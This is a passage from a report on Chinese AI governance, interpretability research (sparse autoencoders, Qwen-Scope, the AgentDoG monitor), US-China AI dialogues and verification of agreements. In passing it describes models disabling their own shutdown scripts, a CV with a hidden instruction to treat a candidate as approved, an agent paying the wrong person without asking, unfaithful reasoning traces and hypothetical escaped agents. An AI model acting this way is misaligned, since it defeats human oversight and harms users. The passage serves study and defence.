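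AI Safety in China reports that two articles in Chinese state media in April 2026 argued against a systematic AI law, saying that conditions were "not ripe" and that such a law would be too rigid for a fast-changing technology. The Safety Governance Framework supports the second argument. In 2024 TC260 treated uncontrollable AI as a future possibility, and two years later it was describing models that disabled their own shutdown scripts. TC260 could revise its guidance each September, while a legislature would probably have taken much longer to amend a detailed statute.

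But TC260's guidance cannot force a developer to open an unreleased model to inspectors. The Nanjing scholars' approach might partly solve this problem. Chen Kun, the lead author, has proposed a basic law alongside separate laws on risk, innovation and the public sector. The basic law could establish who has to provide evidence about a dangerous model, while TC260 kept the technical tests up to date. A short law, however, could repeat "explainability" as a principle and leave the difficult decisions, including who may examine a model's internals, to rules not yet written.

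## 2024–2026: looking inside large language models in Chinese laboratories

An inspector allowed to examine a model's internals would still need a way to interpret them. A language model processes text in a series of layers, and each layer produces a list of several thousand numbers for every token (a word or part of a word). Reading the numbers one at a time doesn't help much, because a single neuron often responds to several unrelated things. According to the superposition hypothesis, this happens because a model represents more concepts than it has neurons. In this account, each concept is a direction, a particular pattern across many neurons, and only a few concepts are active at once.

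If that is right, researchers should be able to find the directions and label them. Since 2024, several Chinese laboratories have tried this with sparse autoencoders, a method first developed abroad.

### Rebuilding a layer from a few features

A sparse autoencoder is a small second network that learns from the activity of one layer of the model under study. He, Shu and colleagues (2024), in *Llama Scope*, describe a version that works as follows:

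1. Run a large amount of text through the model and record the layer's activity, x.
2. Encode x by giving a score to each of many thousands of candidate features. Negative scores become zero.
3. Keep the k highest scores and set all the others to zero.
4. Rebuild the activity. Each feature has its own direction, so multiply each remaining score by its direction and add up the results.
5. Compare the rebuilt activity, x̂, with the original, adjust the autoencoder to reduce the error, and repeat.

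In symbols:

f = TopK(ReLU(W_enc · x + b_enc))
x̂ = W_dec · f + b_dec
error = ‖x − x̂‖²

ReLU sets negative scores to zero, W_enc and W_dec are tables of learned weights, and the two b terms are learned constants.

In a toy example, a layer has only two numbers, x = (3.1, 3.9), and an autoencoder has three features with directions A = (1, 0), B = (0, 1) and C = (0.6, 0.8). If the encoder uses the same directions and no constants, A scores 3.1, B scores 3.9 and C scores 0.6 × 3.1 + 0.8 × 3.9 = 4.98. With k = 1, only the highest-scoring feature, C, is kept. The rebuilt activity is 4.98 × (0.6, 0.8) = (2.99, 3.98), so one feature is enough to approximate both numbers.

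The autoencoder is trained without a list of concepts to look for, so researchers label its features afterwards, either by reading the texts on which each one is most active or by using another language model to do so. He and colleagues used GPT-4o to describe 768 features from 20 texts each and checked some of them by hand. About 10% showed no recognisable pattern. The check covered only the texts with the strongest activity, so a feature with a clear label may still respond weakly to unrelated text.

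### Llama Scope and LinguaLens

He et al., mostly at Fudan University with some at Shanghai AI Lab, studied Llama-3.1-8B, an open-weight model from the American company Meta. They trained 256 autoencoders, one for each combination of 32 layers, four positions within a layer and two sizes (about 32,000 and 128,000 features). Their autoencoders reconstructed the model's internal activity at least as well as an older design did, using about 50 active features per token instead of 150.

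To test how much information the rebuilding loses, the team also put the rebuilt activity back into the model and let the model continue. For a middle layer, this raised the model's prediction error by 0.162, meaning it gave the correct next token about 15% less probability on average. The features therefore captured most but not all of what the model used at that layer.

The features an autoencoder finds also depend on its size. The larger version had a feature specific to Brexit, while the closest match in the smaller version responded to historical movements in general. So if an inspector finds no feature for a dangerous subject, the autoencoder may just have been too small.

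Jing, Yao and colleagues (2025), mainly at Tsinghua University, asked in *LinguaLens* whether such features correspond to phenomena linguists already recognise. They chose 99 phenomena in English and 46 in Chinese, such as the passive voice, politeness and metaphor. For each, they wrote 50 sentences that contained it and 50 nearly identical ones that did not, for example changing "is eaten" to "eats". They then looked for autoencoder features that switched on and off with the change, again in Llama-3.1-8B.

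They found many such features. Those for word forms and basic grammar appeared mostly in the first few layers, and those for figurative meaning in the later ones. In a sentence that used "fire" as a metaphor for the sun, the feature for fire was active at layer 6, and by layer 15 the feature for the sun was active as well, although the sentence did not contain the word "sun". Chinese and English shared more features for meaning and social use than for grammar.

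Changing the model's behaviour proved harder. The team strengthened or removed one feature at a time and had GPT-4o judge whether the output changed as expected, using randomly chosen features as a control. Strengthening a politeness feature worked in 60% of trials, against 32% for the control. Removing a simile feature worked in 48%, slightly less often than the control's 52%. Jing and colleagues suggest that several features control the same phenomenon, so the others compensate when one is missing. They acknowledge that these interventions are less effective and less stable than ordinary fine-tuning (further training on selected examples).

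### Alibaba's Qwen-Scope

Both university teams worked on an American model. In April 2026 Alibaba's Qwen team released 544 autoencoders for seven of its own models. *Qwen-Scope* (2026) describes the release, which is divided into 14 sets, each with one autoencoder for every layer of a model.

| Model | Layers | Numbers per layer | Features | k |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 28 | 2,048 | 32K | 50 or 100 |
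| Qwen3-8B | 36 | 4,096 | 64K | 50 or 100 |
| Qwen3.5-2B | 24 | 2,048 | 32K | 50 or 100 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 32 | 4,096 | 64K | 50 or 100 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 64 | 5,120 | 80K | 50 or 100 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 48 | 2,048 | 32K or 128K | 50 (32K) or 100 (128K) |
| Qwen3.5-35B-A3B | 40 | 2,048 | 32K or 128K | 50 (32K) or 100 (128K) |

The last two are mixture-of-experts models, which use only some of their parameters for each token. In Qwen3-8B, an autoencoder with k = 50 uses 50 of its about 65,000 features to describe 4,096 numbers.

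Six of the seven are base models, which have not yet had the further training that turns a model into a chatbot. *Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) therefore offers a separate suite, trained on public text, for the chat versions of Qwen3. The gap may not be serious, because He and colleagues found that most of their autoencoders also worked well on the chat version of Llama. But developers also teach a model what to refuse during chat training, so an inspector would want to test whether the autoencoders still work on each chat model.

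Outsiders can download and use Alibaba's autoencoders but cannot fully reproduce them. Alibaba Cloud says the team trained them on 0.5 billion tokens from the models' own training data, which is not public. The team also discarded unusually large activity, which occurs mostly at the first token of a text. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), which re-tested six of the autoencoders, notes that Alibaba does not specify the threshold for discarding activity.

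### Chinese words in an English answer

The clearest example in *Qwen-Scope* concerns a fault that users had probably noticed, where Chinese text appears in the middle of an answer to an English question. The team ranked the features by their activity during such an answer and found a very active one, number 6159, that corresponded to Chinese text. When they suppressed it, the answer stayed in English.

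The technique is called steering:

h′ = h + αd

Here h is the layer's activity, d is the feature's direction and α is the strength of the change. A positive α strengthens the feature and a negative one weakens it. In the earlier two-number example, h = (3.1, 3.9) and d = (0.6, 0.8), so an α of −5 gives h′ = (0.1, −0.1) and almost removes the activity that feature C described. The model then continues from the altered numbers with its parameters unchanged. In another example, the team strengthened a different feature, and the model continued a modern Chinese story in a classical style.

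Further tests give good evidence that the language feature helps cause the fault. The feature's value rose over several tokens before the first Chinese token appeared. Subtracting the feature just before that token made the switch to Chinese less common, while subtracting the feature for an unrelated language had almost no effect.

Steering has to be repeated for every token, so the team also looked for a permanent fix. During fine-tuning, they added a penalty whenever a Chinese feature became more active than usual in text in another language. In Qwen3-1.7B, this cut the share of answers with unwanted Chinese from 0.81% to 0.22% and eliminated unwanted Korean. In the larger Qwen3-8B, unwanted Chinese fell much less, from 0.96% to 0.66%, only slightly below the 0.70% that two competing methods each reached. Scores on other tests rose or fell by up to 2.9 points.

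### What the safety results measure

Most of the uses in *Qwen-Scope* improve the product or save money, and only two are directly about safety.

| Use | Main result | What it mainly serves |
|---|---|---|
| Detecting toxic text | F1 above 0.90 in English | Safety and content moderation |
| Writing safety training data | Accuracy of 77.75%, against 71.75% with ordinary data | Safety, but the gain is in fewer wrongful refusals |
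| Preventing unwanted languages | Falls of 26% to 100%, depending on model and language | Product quality |
| Preventing endless repetition | Much less repetition than with ordinary training | Product quality |
| Finding overlap between tests | Correlation of 0.85 with a much costlier method | Cheaper evaluation |

For toxicity, the team compared 2,000 toxic and 2,000 clean texts in each of 13 languages and picked the features that were active more often in the toxic ones. A new text is classed as toxic if any chosen feature is active anywhere in it. The F1 score combines the share of toxic texts caught with the share of flagged texts that were toxic, and a perfect score is 1. A tenth of the examples was enough for about 99% of the performance. A moderator can also see which feature caused a text to be flagged, and at which word. But *Qwen-Scope* gives no score for an ordinary trained classifier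 on the same texts, so it is unclear how much accuracy, if any, is lost by using this more transparent method. Features chosen from English examples worked well in Russian and French, and less well in Arabic, Chinese and especially Amharic.

The second safety use begins with a search for gaps. The team listed features related to safety, found those that the existing training examples never activated, and had a language model write new examples to activate them. They kept an example only if it did. The new data reached 99.74% of the target features. The team then fine-tuned Qwen3-8B on several mixtures of data:

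| Safety training examples | Harmful requests that succeeded | Harmless requests refused | Safety accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8,000 ordinary | 22.0% | 34.5% | 71.75% |
| 4,000 ordinary, 4,000 synthetic without target features | 20.0% | 36.0% | 72.00% |
| 4,000 ordinary, 4,000 synthetic with target features | 24.0% | 20.5% | 77.75% |
| 120,000 ordinary | 21.0% | 21.5% | 78.75% |

The accuracy figure is 100% minus the average of the two error rates. It rose because the model refused far fewer harmless requests, while slightly more harmful ones succeeded. The drop in refusals is useful, since a model that refuses a third of harmless requests is irritating to use, and the standard behind the large-model filing also limits wrongful refusals. But it would be misleading to say the method made the model harder to misuse. Alibaba Cloud's claim of a roughly 15-fold gain in data efficiency apparently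 comes from the same table, where 8,000 examples did almost as well as 120,000.

The work on repetition shows another limit of steering. Models occasionally repeat the same text without end, but too rarely for ordinary reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) to correct it. The team found features that became very active during these loops, but could not just suppress them because they were also active when a model had a good reason to repeat a user's question. Instead, the team strengthened the features in one answer from each group, so that the model produced a loop and learned to avoid it. This quickly reduced repetition in all three models tested.

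The team had first tried using steering to produce better answers for the model to learn from. This failed on tasks that need several exact steps and risked making the text less fluent. They concluded that bad behaviour is easier to induce than correct behaviour. This suggests that steering may be more useful for provoking faults in safety tests than for keeping a model safe in use.

### Whether readable features are useful

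Researchers often assume that a feature people can understand is also useful for controlling a model. Wang, Hu and colleagues (2025) tested this on 90 autoencoders in *Does higher interpretability imply better utility?*, a study from Hong Kong and Shenzhen that appeared at the machine-learning conference ICLR in 2026. The autoencoders covered every combination of three models (including Alibaba's Qwen-2.5-3B), five designs and six levels of sparsity.

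Each autoencoder received two scores. For interpretability, a language model wrote a description of a feature and then used the description to predict which new texts would activate that feature. For steering, the team strengthened a feature, such as one for cake, and a language model judged whether the answer mentioned cake, still followed the instruction and read fluently. An answer scored highly only if it did reasonably well on all three.

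The two rankings agreed only weakly, with a Kendall's τ of 0.298 on a scale from −1 to 1. If two of the autoencoders are picked at random, the more interpretable one is also better at steering about 65% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. Wang and colleagues then selected the features that most changed the model's confidence about the next token. This improved steering by 52.52% over the best earlier selection method, but among these features the link between interpretability and steering disappeared.

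The weak link may not apply to Alibaba's autoencoders, because the correlation varied greatly with sparsity. It was 0.54 with about 50 active features per token and −0.22, which could be chance, with 520. The autoencoders in *Qwen-Scope* use 50 or 100, where the link is stronger. However, each correlation comes from only 15 autoencoders, all smaller than Alibaba's, and language models judged both scores.

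*AxBench* (2025), the source of the steering test, however, found that even simple methods steer models better than sparse autoencoders do. This matters less to an inspector than to a developer, because the inspector mainly wants to know what the model is responding to and can use steering to check a suspicion even if the resulting answer isn't fluent. The information an autoencoder loses is a more serious problem for the inspector. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* also measured this loss for Google's autoencoders. One for a small Gemma model left 23% of the variation in a layer unexplained with about 38 active features, and another left 19% unexplained with about 76. The unexplained variation could be noise, or it could include the behaviour the inspector is looking for.

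### Finding the sentence that misled an agent

AgentDoG, Shanghai AI Lab's monitor for agents, works from the record of an agent's actions, not from its internal activity. *AgentDoG* (2026) reports how often it gave the right diagnosis on the lab's own benchmark:

| Question | Possible answers | AgentDoG (4B version) | Best general model tested |
|---|---|---|---|
| Where did the risk come from? | 8 | 82.0% | 41.6% |
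| How did the agent fail? | 14 | 32.4% | 22.4% |
| What harm could follow? | 10 | 58.4% | 38.0% |

AgentDoG separated safe from unsafe runs with 92.8% accuracy, compared with 90.0% for GPT-5.2. But it was wrong about two times in three about how the agent failed, which is what an engineer would most need to know to fix the problem. The comparison favours AgentDoG because the lab generated the training examples and the benchmark with the same procedure and categories, although with different software tools. People reviewed all 227 runs on which four language models had disagreed, but only a fifth of the other 273.

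A second part of the system looks for the text that led to a particular action. It first measures how much each step made the action more likely:

Δᵢ = log p(action | steps 1 to i) − log p(action | steps 1 to i−1)

In one case, a recruitment agent arranged an interview after reading a CV with a hidden instruction to ignore the previous content and treat the candidate as already approved. If the probability of that action rose from 5% to 60% when the CV appeared, the step where it appeared would score log(0.60/0.05) ≈ 2.5, while a step that changed nothing would score 0. The system then examines each sentence of the CV by removing it and by keeping only that sentence. In the lab's test, the hidden instruction scored highest, above the candidate's real details.

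In another case, a user asked an agent to send 200 yuan to Zhang Wei on WeChat. The search found a colleague, a classmate and a gym trainer with that name. The agent assumed the user meant the colleague and paid without asking. AgentDoG ranked that assumption among the three most important steps. The untrained version of the same model instead picked the payment confirmation, which arrived after the agent had made its choice.

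These examples are persuasive, but the lab calculated the probabilities with AgentDoG's own 4-billion-parameter model. The scores therefore show which text makes the action more probable under that model. If the agent runs on a different model, the real cause of its action may be different. An investigator with access to the agent's model could avoid this problem by using it to calculate the probabilities. The lab has continued the work with *AgentDoG 1.5* (2026), which also evaluates an agent's whole run and is meant to be cheaper to use.

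### Reading a model's written reasoning

The agent that paid the wrong Zhang Wei had written down its assumption, so anyone reading its reasoning could have found the mistake. DeepSeek made such reading possible on a large scale in January 2025 with R1, an open-weight model that shows its full chain of thought. Alibaba's QwQ-32B does the same. Outsiders can read this text without special tools, which makes it the most accessible evidence about how Chinese models reach their answers.

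DeepSeek's R1 writes out its reasoning before answering, but this text is not a record of the model's computation. According to the company's paper on R1, published in *Nature* in September 2025, training mainly rewarded correct final answers and the required format. Neither reward checks whether the written steps caused the answer. DeepSeek also rewarded R1 for keeping its reasoning in one language, because an earlier version had mixed languages. This made the reasoning easier to read, but not necessarily a more accurate account of what the model did.

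In the loan experiments described earlier, QwQ-32B mostly left gender out of its reasoning even when it affected the decision. A sparse autoencoder might help researchers detect this. They could look for a gender feature that is active while the model decides, then suppress it and see whether decisions change. Suppressing the feature is essential, since it may be active only because the application contains a woman's name. *Qwen-Scope* suggests using features to study long chains of reasoning, but the team has not yet done so.

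Technical reports help explain how a company built its model. They are most useful when they include failures, as *Qwen-Scope* does in describing an unsuccessful attempt to steer a model towards better answers. But the company still chooses what to include. Alibaba describes the training data as "in-house", which gives outsiders nothing to check.

### Compared with work abroad

Chinese groups started later than American ones and have mostly worked on smaller models. The table takes comparisons from He and colleagues and from *Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders*, and adds details from *Qwen-Scope* and *Gemma Scope* (Lieberum, Rajamanoharan and colleagues, 2024).

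| Developer | Model studied | Features per autoencoder | Layers | Open weights? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Claude 3 Sonnet | 1 million to 34 million | One, in the middle | No |
| OpenAI | GPT-4 | 128K to 16 million | One, near the end | No |
| Google DeepMind | Gemma 2 (2B and 9B, parts of 27B) | 16K to 1 million | All, except in the 27B model | Yes |
| Fudan University | Llama-3.1-8B | 32K and 128K | All | Yes |
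| Alibaba | Seven Qwen models, 1.7B to 35B | 32K to 128K | All | Yes |

In 2024 Anthropic and OpenAI were already studying leading commercial models using far more features than any Chinese suite has. Alibaba's suite also leaves out larger models such as Qwen3-235B-A22B. But outsiders can run Alibaba's models and autoencoders together and repeat its experiments, which they could not do with Claude or GPT-4. Lieberum and colleagues note that the cost of training a full suite limits research outside industry. This helps explain why Alibaba's release is useful to universities and why LinguaLens relied on ready-made autoencoders.

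The size of the field is harder to establish. Concordia AI reported a small share for interpretability, but its review ended in May 2024, before any of the work described here. The groups at Alibaba, Fudan, Tsinghua and Shanghai AI Lab, some of which overlap, are productive. Their output alone does not show whether interpretability's share has grown, because research on other safety topics may have grown just as fast.

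### Whether regulation drove the research

There is little sign that regulation prompted this research. *Qwen-Scope* cites no law or standard as a motive. It begins with the difficulty of inspecting and improving models, and Alibaba Cloud presents the result as a tool for developers. Customers dislike unwanted Chinese text and endless repetition in a model's output, whatever the law requires. The AgentDoG paper also gives a technical reason, that existing safety filters were not designed for agents. A company might not mention private encouragement from officials, but commercial and scientific motives are enough to explain these projects.

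The state has had more influence through funding. Jing and colleagues acknowledge support for LinguaLens from the National Natural Science Foundation of China and its Beijing counterpart. Public money also supported the earlier research on word interactions.

Some of this work reflects China's content rules. *Qwen-Scope*'s terms of use forbid using the tools to spread material that violates "socialist core values", the phrase at the start of the 2023 generative AI measures. AgentDoG's list of harmful output includes politically sensitive material. A cheap toxicity detector could also help a company meet its duty to screen content, although an ordinary classifier would satisfy the rules equally well.

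*Qwen-Scope* also suggests, as future research, that features might reveal deception or hidden objectives that do not show in a model's output. This would help with the problem TC260 raised in its 2026 framework, but the paper reports no experiment on the idea.

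## 2023–2026: what governments have agreed with China about AI safety

None of the main AI safety texts that China has agreed with other governments since 2023 would require a laboratory in Shanghai or San Francisco to tell anyone abroad if it found signs of deception inside a model. The texts encourage testing and exchanges of views, and in September 2026 China and the United States also agreed to set up a channel for AI incidents. Scientists from both countries have asked for much more.

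### Declarations without inspectors

China, the United States, 26 other countries and the EU signed the Bletchley Declaration at the first AI Safety Summit, in England in November 2023. Wu Zhaohui, a vice-minister of science and technology, represented China. Under the declaration, developers of the most powerful models have a "particularly strong responsibility" for safety, which they should meet through measures such as testing and evaluation. The signatories only "encourage" developers to be transparent about their plans to measure and reduce dangerous capabilities, so a company that published nothing would not breach the declaration.

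The next day, a smaller group of governments and companies agreed to work together on testing new models before and after release. This commitment was more practical, but China was not part of the group. The Chinese government also did not sign the ministers' statement at the Seoul summit in May 2024, although Zhipu signed the company pledge there. In Paris in February 2025, China signed a general statement in favour of transparent and safe AI, while the United States and Britain declined.

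American and Chinese officials held their first talks devoted to AI in Geneva on 14 May 2024 but issued no joint text. The American side raised China's misuse of AI, and the Chinese side objected to American technology restrictions. That November, in Lima, Presidents Biden and Xi agreed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons, but neither government offered the other a way to verify the commitment.

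In July 2025, Chinese Premier Li Qiang presented a Global AI Governance Action Plan at the World AI Conference in Shanghai. The plan calls for systems to test and evaluate AI risks, for countries to share information about threats, and for research to make AI more explainable and transparent. These recommendations do not bind other governments or companies. Li also proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization, provisionally based in Shanghai, to coordinate rules and help developing countries gain access to AI. The proposal did not include powers of inspection.

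At the same conference a year later, China formed AI partnerships with 28 nations, mainly from the Global South, according to Asia Times. Governments that come to depend on Chinese models would have their own reasons to ask for test results, and might find it easier to ask than the US government would.

### Two versions of one agreement

When President Trump visited Beijing in May 2026, he and President Xi agreed that their governments would hold a dialogue on AI, according to a Chinese spokesperson cited in Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026). But they signed nothing on the subject, as Stan (2026) pointed out in *The last Trump-Xi AI talks produced nothing. Round two*.

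The first session took place in New York in September, as part of trade negotiations. Vice Premier He Lifeng and US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent led the session, according to a Chinese Commerce Ministry statement quoted by the news site Wallstreetcn (2026). Neither man runs an agency that tests models. The *Hong Kong Economic Journal* (2026) reported that Bessent said afterwards he wanted protocols on the main risks, including runaway AI agents and attacks by non-state groups.

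Trump seemed to want less. On the day he received Xi at the White House, he said of AI: "I want to leave it exactly where it is" (Political Wire's *Trump Says No Moves Toward U.S.-China AI Guardrails* (2026)). Within two days, both governments had nevertheless announced a dialogue and an incident channel. ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes the two texts:

| Subject | White House | Chinese State Council |
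|---|---|---|
| Name | "U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" | "China-U.S. AI Dialogue" |
| Purpose | "to exchange views on risks and benefits related to SI" | "to exchange views on risks and benefits related to AI" |
| Next exchange | "by November 2026" | "in November 2026" |
| Incidents | "a bilateral communication channel for SI incidents" | "a bilateral communication channel for AI incidents" |

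*U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that the White House announced both sides had agreed to use the term "super intelligence", Trump's preferred name for all AI. The Chinese text, however, kept the ordinary term. Many researchers reserve "superintelligence" for systems far more capable than people, so it could be unclear whether a future promise about "super intelligence" covers every chatbot or no existing model.

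On substance the two versions hardly differ. They commit the governments to exchange views, and neither passage mentions testing or verification.

### What would count as an incident

The incident channel comes closest to a duty to disclose, but neither government has published the details that its value depends on. Stan (2026) notes in *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* that the White House fact sheet does not define an incident. American negotiators had proposed alerts for incidents that threaten national security. The Chinese commentator Wang Zhiyuan (2026) writes in *中美AI具体谈了什么？* (roughly, "What did China and the US actually discuss on AI?") that the two sides disagree mainly over who decides that a threat is serious enough, and that China insists on equal treatment.

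Wang Zhiyuan also retells a CNN report about an American military analyst who used a chatbot in spring 2026 to help assess a Chinese cargo ship in the Middle East. The resulting assessment was wrong: it said the ship was carrying nuclear weapons components to Iran. Aircraft had taken off and special forces were preparing to board when a senior analyst reread the assessment and rejected it. The Pentagon declined to comment.

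An AI error had almost caused a clash between two nuclear powers, and few incidents would better justify an alert. But to send one, the Americans would have had to admit to Beijing that they had nearly boarded a Chinese ship because of a chatbot's mistake. The channel works only when the side with embarrassing information chooses to share it, so China could not have learned of the error that way if the Americans had kept quiet.

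The side that receives an alert may not be able to verify all of it from its own records. Suppose Washington warned Beijing that an American company's agent had escaped from a test and was attacking Chinese servers. Chinese engineers could confirm the attack from their own network records, but they would need American records to confirm that it was an accident and that the company had stopped every copy of the agent. By mid-November the two governments had not announced who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026).

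The channel could still be useful. In *Before the first AI crisis, Washington and Beijing need a habit*, Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026) argue for regular contact before an emergency. Officials who already know each other will probably find it easier to judge whether a warning is sincere.

### Whether the November exchange took place

In a speech in New York on 10 November, Bessent said the two sides expected to "exchange best practices for evaluating and testing advanced models before their release" (ChinaTechNews' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026)). Neither government has come closer to putting testing on the bilateral agenda. But exchanging practices could mean only that each side describes its methods. China, for example, could explain the question banks in its large-model filing without revealing how any model scored.

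The Chinese account of preparations was less specific. Xinhua's report of a 6 November call between He and Bessent, reprinted by *Beijing News*, covers trade but does not mention AI.

Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November. Trump told NBC that they both favoured at least minimal guardrails for AI, but when asked what "minimal" meant, he said they had not gone into definitions, according to B.T.'s *Trump* (2026), a Danish report based on Reuters. Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026) describes how far apart their public positions were that day.

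The most definite result came a day later, when Bessent said the leaders had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions made with AI, and that AI "should not be allowed to be autonomous for major military actions" (AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026)). This goes further than the 2024 understanding on nuclear weapons. But "major" is undefined, and neither side has explained how the arrangement will work (Udinmwen's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (2026)). Compliance would also be very hard to check. An officer who approves a target in two seconds would count as "involved", and a foreign government would see only the strike, not how the decision was made.

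The leaders discussed AI in November, which may be what both governments meant by the "next exchange". It is unclear whether officials also held a separate working session. Neither government appears to have published a record of such a session or any agreed text on testing or the threshold for alerts. Trump and Xi are due to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December.

### What the scientists asked for

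The unofficial record is much more specific. Since 2023, the International Dialogues on AI Safety have brought together leading Chinese and Western researchers, who end most meetings with a joint statement. Four of these statements deal directly with verification and assurances before deployment.

| Statement | What developers should do | How others should check |
|---|---|---|
| Ditchley Park, October 2023 | Register models above a certain capability; share risk assessments with the authorities | Independent audits; government monitoring of large data centres |
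| Beijing, March 2024 | Register large training runs; keep models from crossing "red lines", including deception of regulators | Make access to global markets depend on national rules that pass an international audit |
| Venice, September 2024 | Demonstrate to their own authorities that a model will not cross the red lines | Research into ways for states to check safety claims by developers and perhaps by other states |
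| Shanghai, July 2025 | Before deployment, carry out internal checks, obtain outside evaluations and submit a safety case | Set verifiable red lines; create a body to standardise evaluation and verification |

A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe enough to use. It puts the burden of proof on the developer, whereas a company can pass a fixed test, such as the one in GB/T 45654-2025, by reaching a required score.

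The Chinese signatories are well connected. Andrew Yao, a Turing Award winner at Tsinghua University, and Zhang Ya-Qin, a former president of Baidu, have signed repeatedly. Signatories of the Beijing statement also include Fu Ying, a former vice foreign minister, Zhang Peng, the chief executive of Zhipu, and Xue Lan, who chaired the expert committee behind China's 2019 governance principles. They signed as individuals, so their signatures do not commit the government or their employers, but the signatures suggest that people whom Chinese officials consult see outside checks on AI as compatible with China's interests.

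Most of the requests would have developers report to their own government first. China's large-model filing already covers part of this, though its tests mainly cover content. The international audit in the Beijing statement would be a much bigger step, because outsiders would have to judge whether Chinese or American rules were good enough. Both governments would probably resist that.

The Singapore Consensus, published in May 2025, has the easier aim of listing research that rivals could sensibly share. More than 100 people contributed to it, and Xue Lan and Zhang Ya-Qin sat on the planning committee with Western researchers such as Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell. The research covers three areas: assessing risks, building trustworthy systems and controlling systems after deployment. One item is secure infrastructure for evaluations, which would let outside auditors examine a model without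 being able to steal it. Airlines' suppliers compete fiercely but still share information about crashes, and AI rivals could share safety research in the same way. This works less well when a safety method also makes a model more capable or profitable.

### Cautious optimism and the American lead

Chinese experts tend to treat the talks as worthwhile even when they produce little. In an assessment published after the Beijing summit, Fudan University (2026) called the long-term prospects for cooperation on AI "promising" and credited the meeting with putting the subject into a more pragmatic framework. After the Washington summit, Wang Zichen of the Center for China and Globalization, a Beijing think tank, saw the emphasis on working-level contact and crisis management as a sign that the two sides wanted more durable stability (ABC News, *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel*,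 2026).

The optimism has limits. A *China Daily* editorial on 12 November accused Washington of promoting cooperation on AI while restricting technology exports to China. Four days later, the United States again tightened its controls on advanced AI chips.

American officials want to negotiate from a lead. In June, Bessent called China getting ahead the "biggest risk" on AI (Seth, 2026, *America's 'biggest risk' on AI is China getting ahead, Bessent says*). In September he warned that "nothing else would matter" if China won the race (Gonzalez, 2026, *US ramps up China rhetoric ahead of upcoming meeting*). After Shenzhen he described the American lead as the best defence against dangerous Chinese models. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, added that dialogue must not "drift toward global governance", a condition that would seem to rule out most of what the scientists proposed.

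Wang Zhiyuan disputes the size of that lead. Stanford's 2026 AI Index put the best American model only 39 points ahead of the best Chinese one in a ranking based on users' preferences, meaning users would prefer the American answer about 55% of the time. But such rankings cover public models and everyday questions, so they are weak evidence about the unreleased models that worry safety researchers most. Neither government can easily measure the other's unreleased models.

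This uncertainty gives both sides a reason to talk and a reason to hold back. According to Chow (2026), in *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests*, former American officials argue that safety talks offer Washington insight into China's advances and vulnerabilities. This is a good argument for attending, but Chinese officials who read it may become more careful about what they disclose.

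### The dispute over distillation

On 8 September 2026, less than two weeks before the New York talks, three American security agencies accused six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, of "industrial-scale" distillation, which means training a model on a stronger model's outputs (The Next Web, *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms*, September 2026). For example, a company might put a million mathematics problems to an American model and train its own model on the worked answers.

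Distillation is common and not in itself illegal, though OpenAI and Anthropic restrict its use for building competitors. Reuters reported in *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals* (November 2026) that Chinese officials had defended it as standard practice during talks in July. One American official told Reuters that Washington saw distillation as the main reason Chinese models had narrowed the gap, but two people familiar with the Chinese developers called it one factor among several. Wang Zhiyuan notes that China answered the September accusation and still went ahead with the dialogue.

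Much of this dispute is factual, and evidence could settle some of it. The American companies have records of which accounts sent which questions. The Chinese companies know what they trained on, and the CAC can require them to explain the sources of their training data. Similar answers from two models would be weaker evidence, because both may have been trained on the same web pages, including pages that contain AI-generated text. No agreement provides for comparing the two sets of records.

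The dispute also discourages openness. A model that shows its full reasoning, as DeepSeek's R1 does, is easier for outsiders to study and for competitors to copy. American companies that fear distillation therefore have a commercial reason to hide the reasoning that a foreign tester would most like to read.

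## What Chinese rules and research could contribute to verifying model behaviour

Suppose a Chinese company tells a foreign government that its deployed chatbot refuses dangerous requests, such as requests for help with attacking a power grid. To check this, the government needs to find out:

1. which model is answering the company's users;
2. how that model responds to dangerous requests in tests;
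3. whether it responds the same way in ordinary use;
4. whether its internals suggest that it would behave differently under other conditions.

The Chinese government would face the same questions about an American chatbot. If a company gives inspectors a safer model than the one it serves to users, even perfect test results don't show how the users' model behaves.

### Which model is running

Outsiders usually start by testing the public product. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) gives three reasons why this isn't enough. Testing the public product reveals nothing about models that a company or an army uses privately. A dishonest company might recognise the testers by their questions or internet addresses and treat them differently. And the answers don't reveal a model's history, such as whether it is easy to misuse because its safeguards were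 always weak or because someone removed them.

They propose that organisations confidentially declare their large computing clusters and how they use them. Checkers would then have four tasks.

| Task | What it means for the chatbot |
|---|---|
| Confirm that declarations are accurate | The declared model really produced the answers |
| Confirm that declared models have the required properties | The model refuses dangerous requests |
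| Rule out undeclared uses of known data centres | The company isn't running another model on the same chips |
| Rule out hidden data centres | The company isn't running one somewhere else |

Anyone trying to cheat would look for the task that checkers do worst, so the scheme is about as reliable as its weakest part. The last two tasks matter most for broad claims, for example that a country has no dangerous models in large-scale use.

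Baker and colleagues describe six largely independent "layers" of verification. In principle, each could cover all four tasks.

| Layer | How it would work | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Security features in AI chips | Chips log traces of what they run, for confidential analysis | Unsolved technical problems; one side may distrust the chip's supplier |
| Network taps | Devices that both sides have vetted copy the data passing between chips | The strongest versions need redesigned hardware |
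| Analog sensors | Power meters and similar instruments show how much computing took place, and trusted chips repeat samples of it | Small violations can hide in the margin of error |
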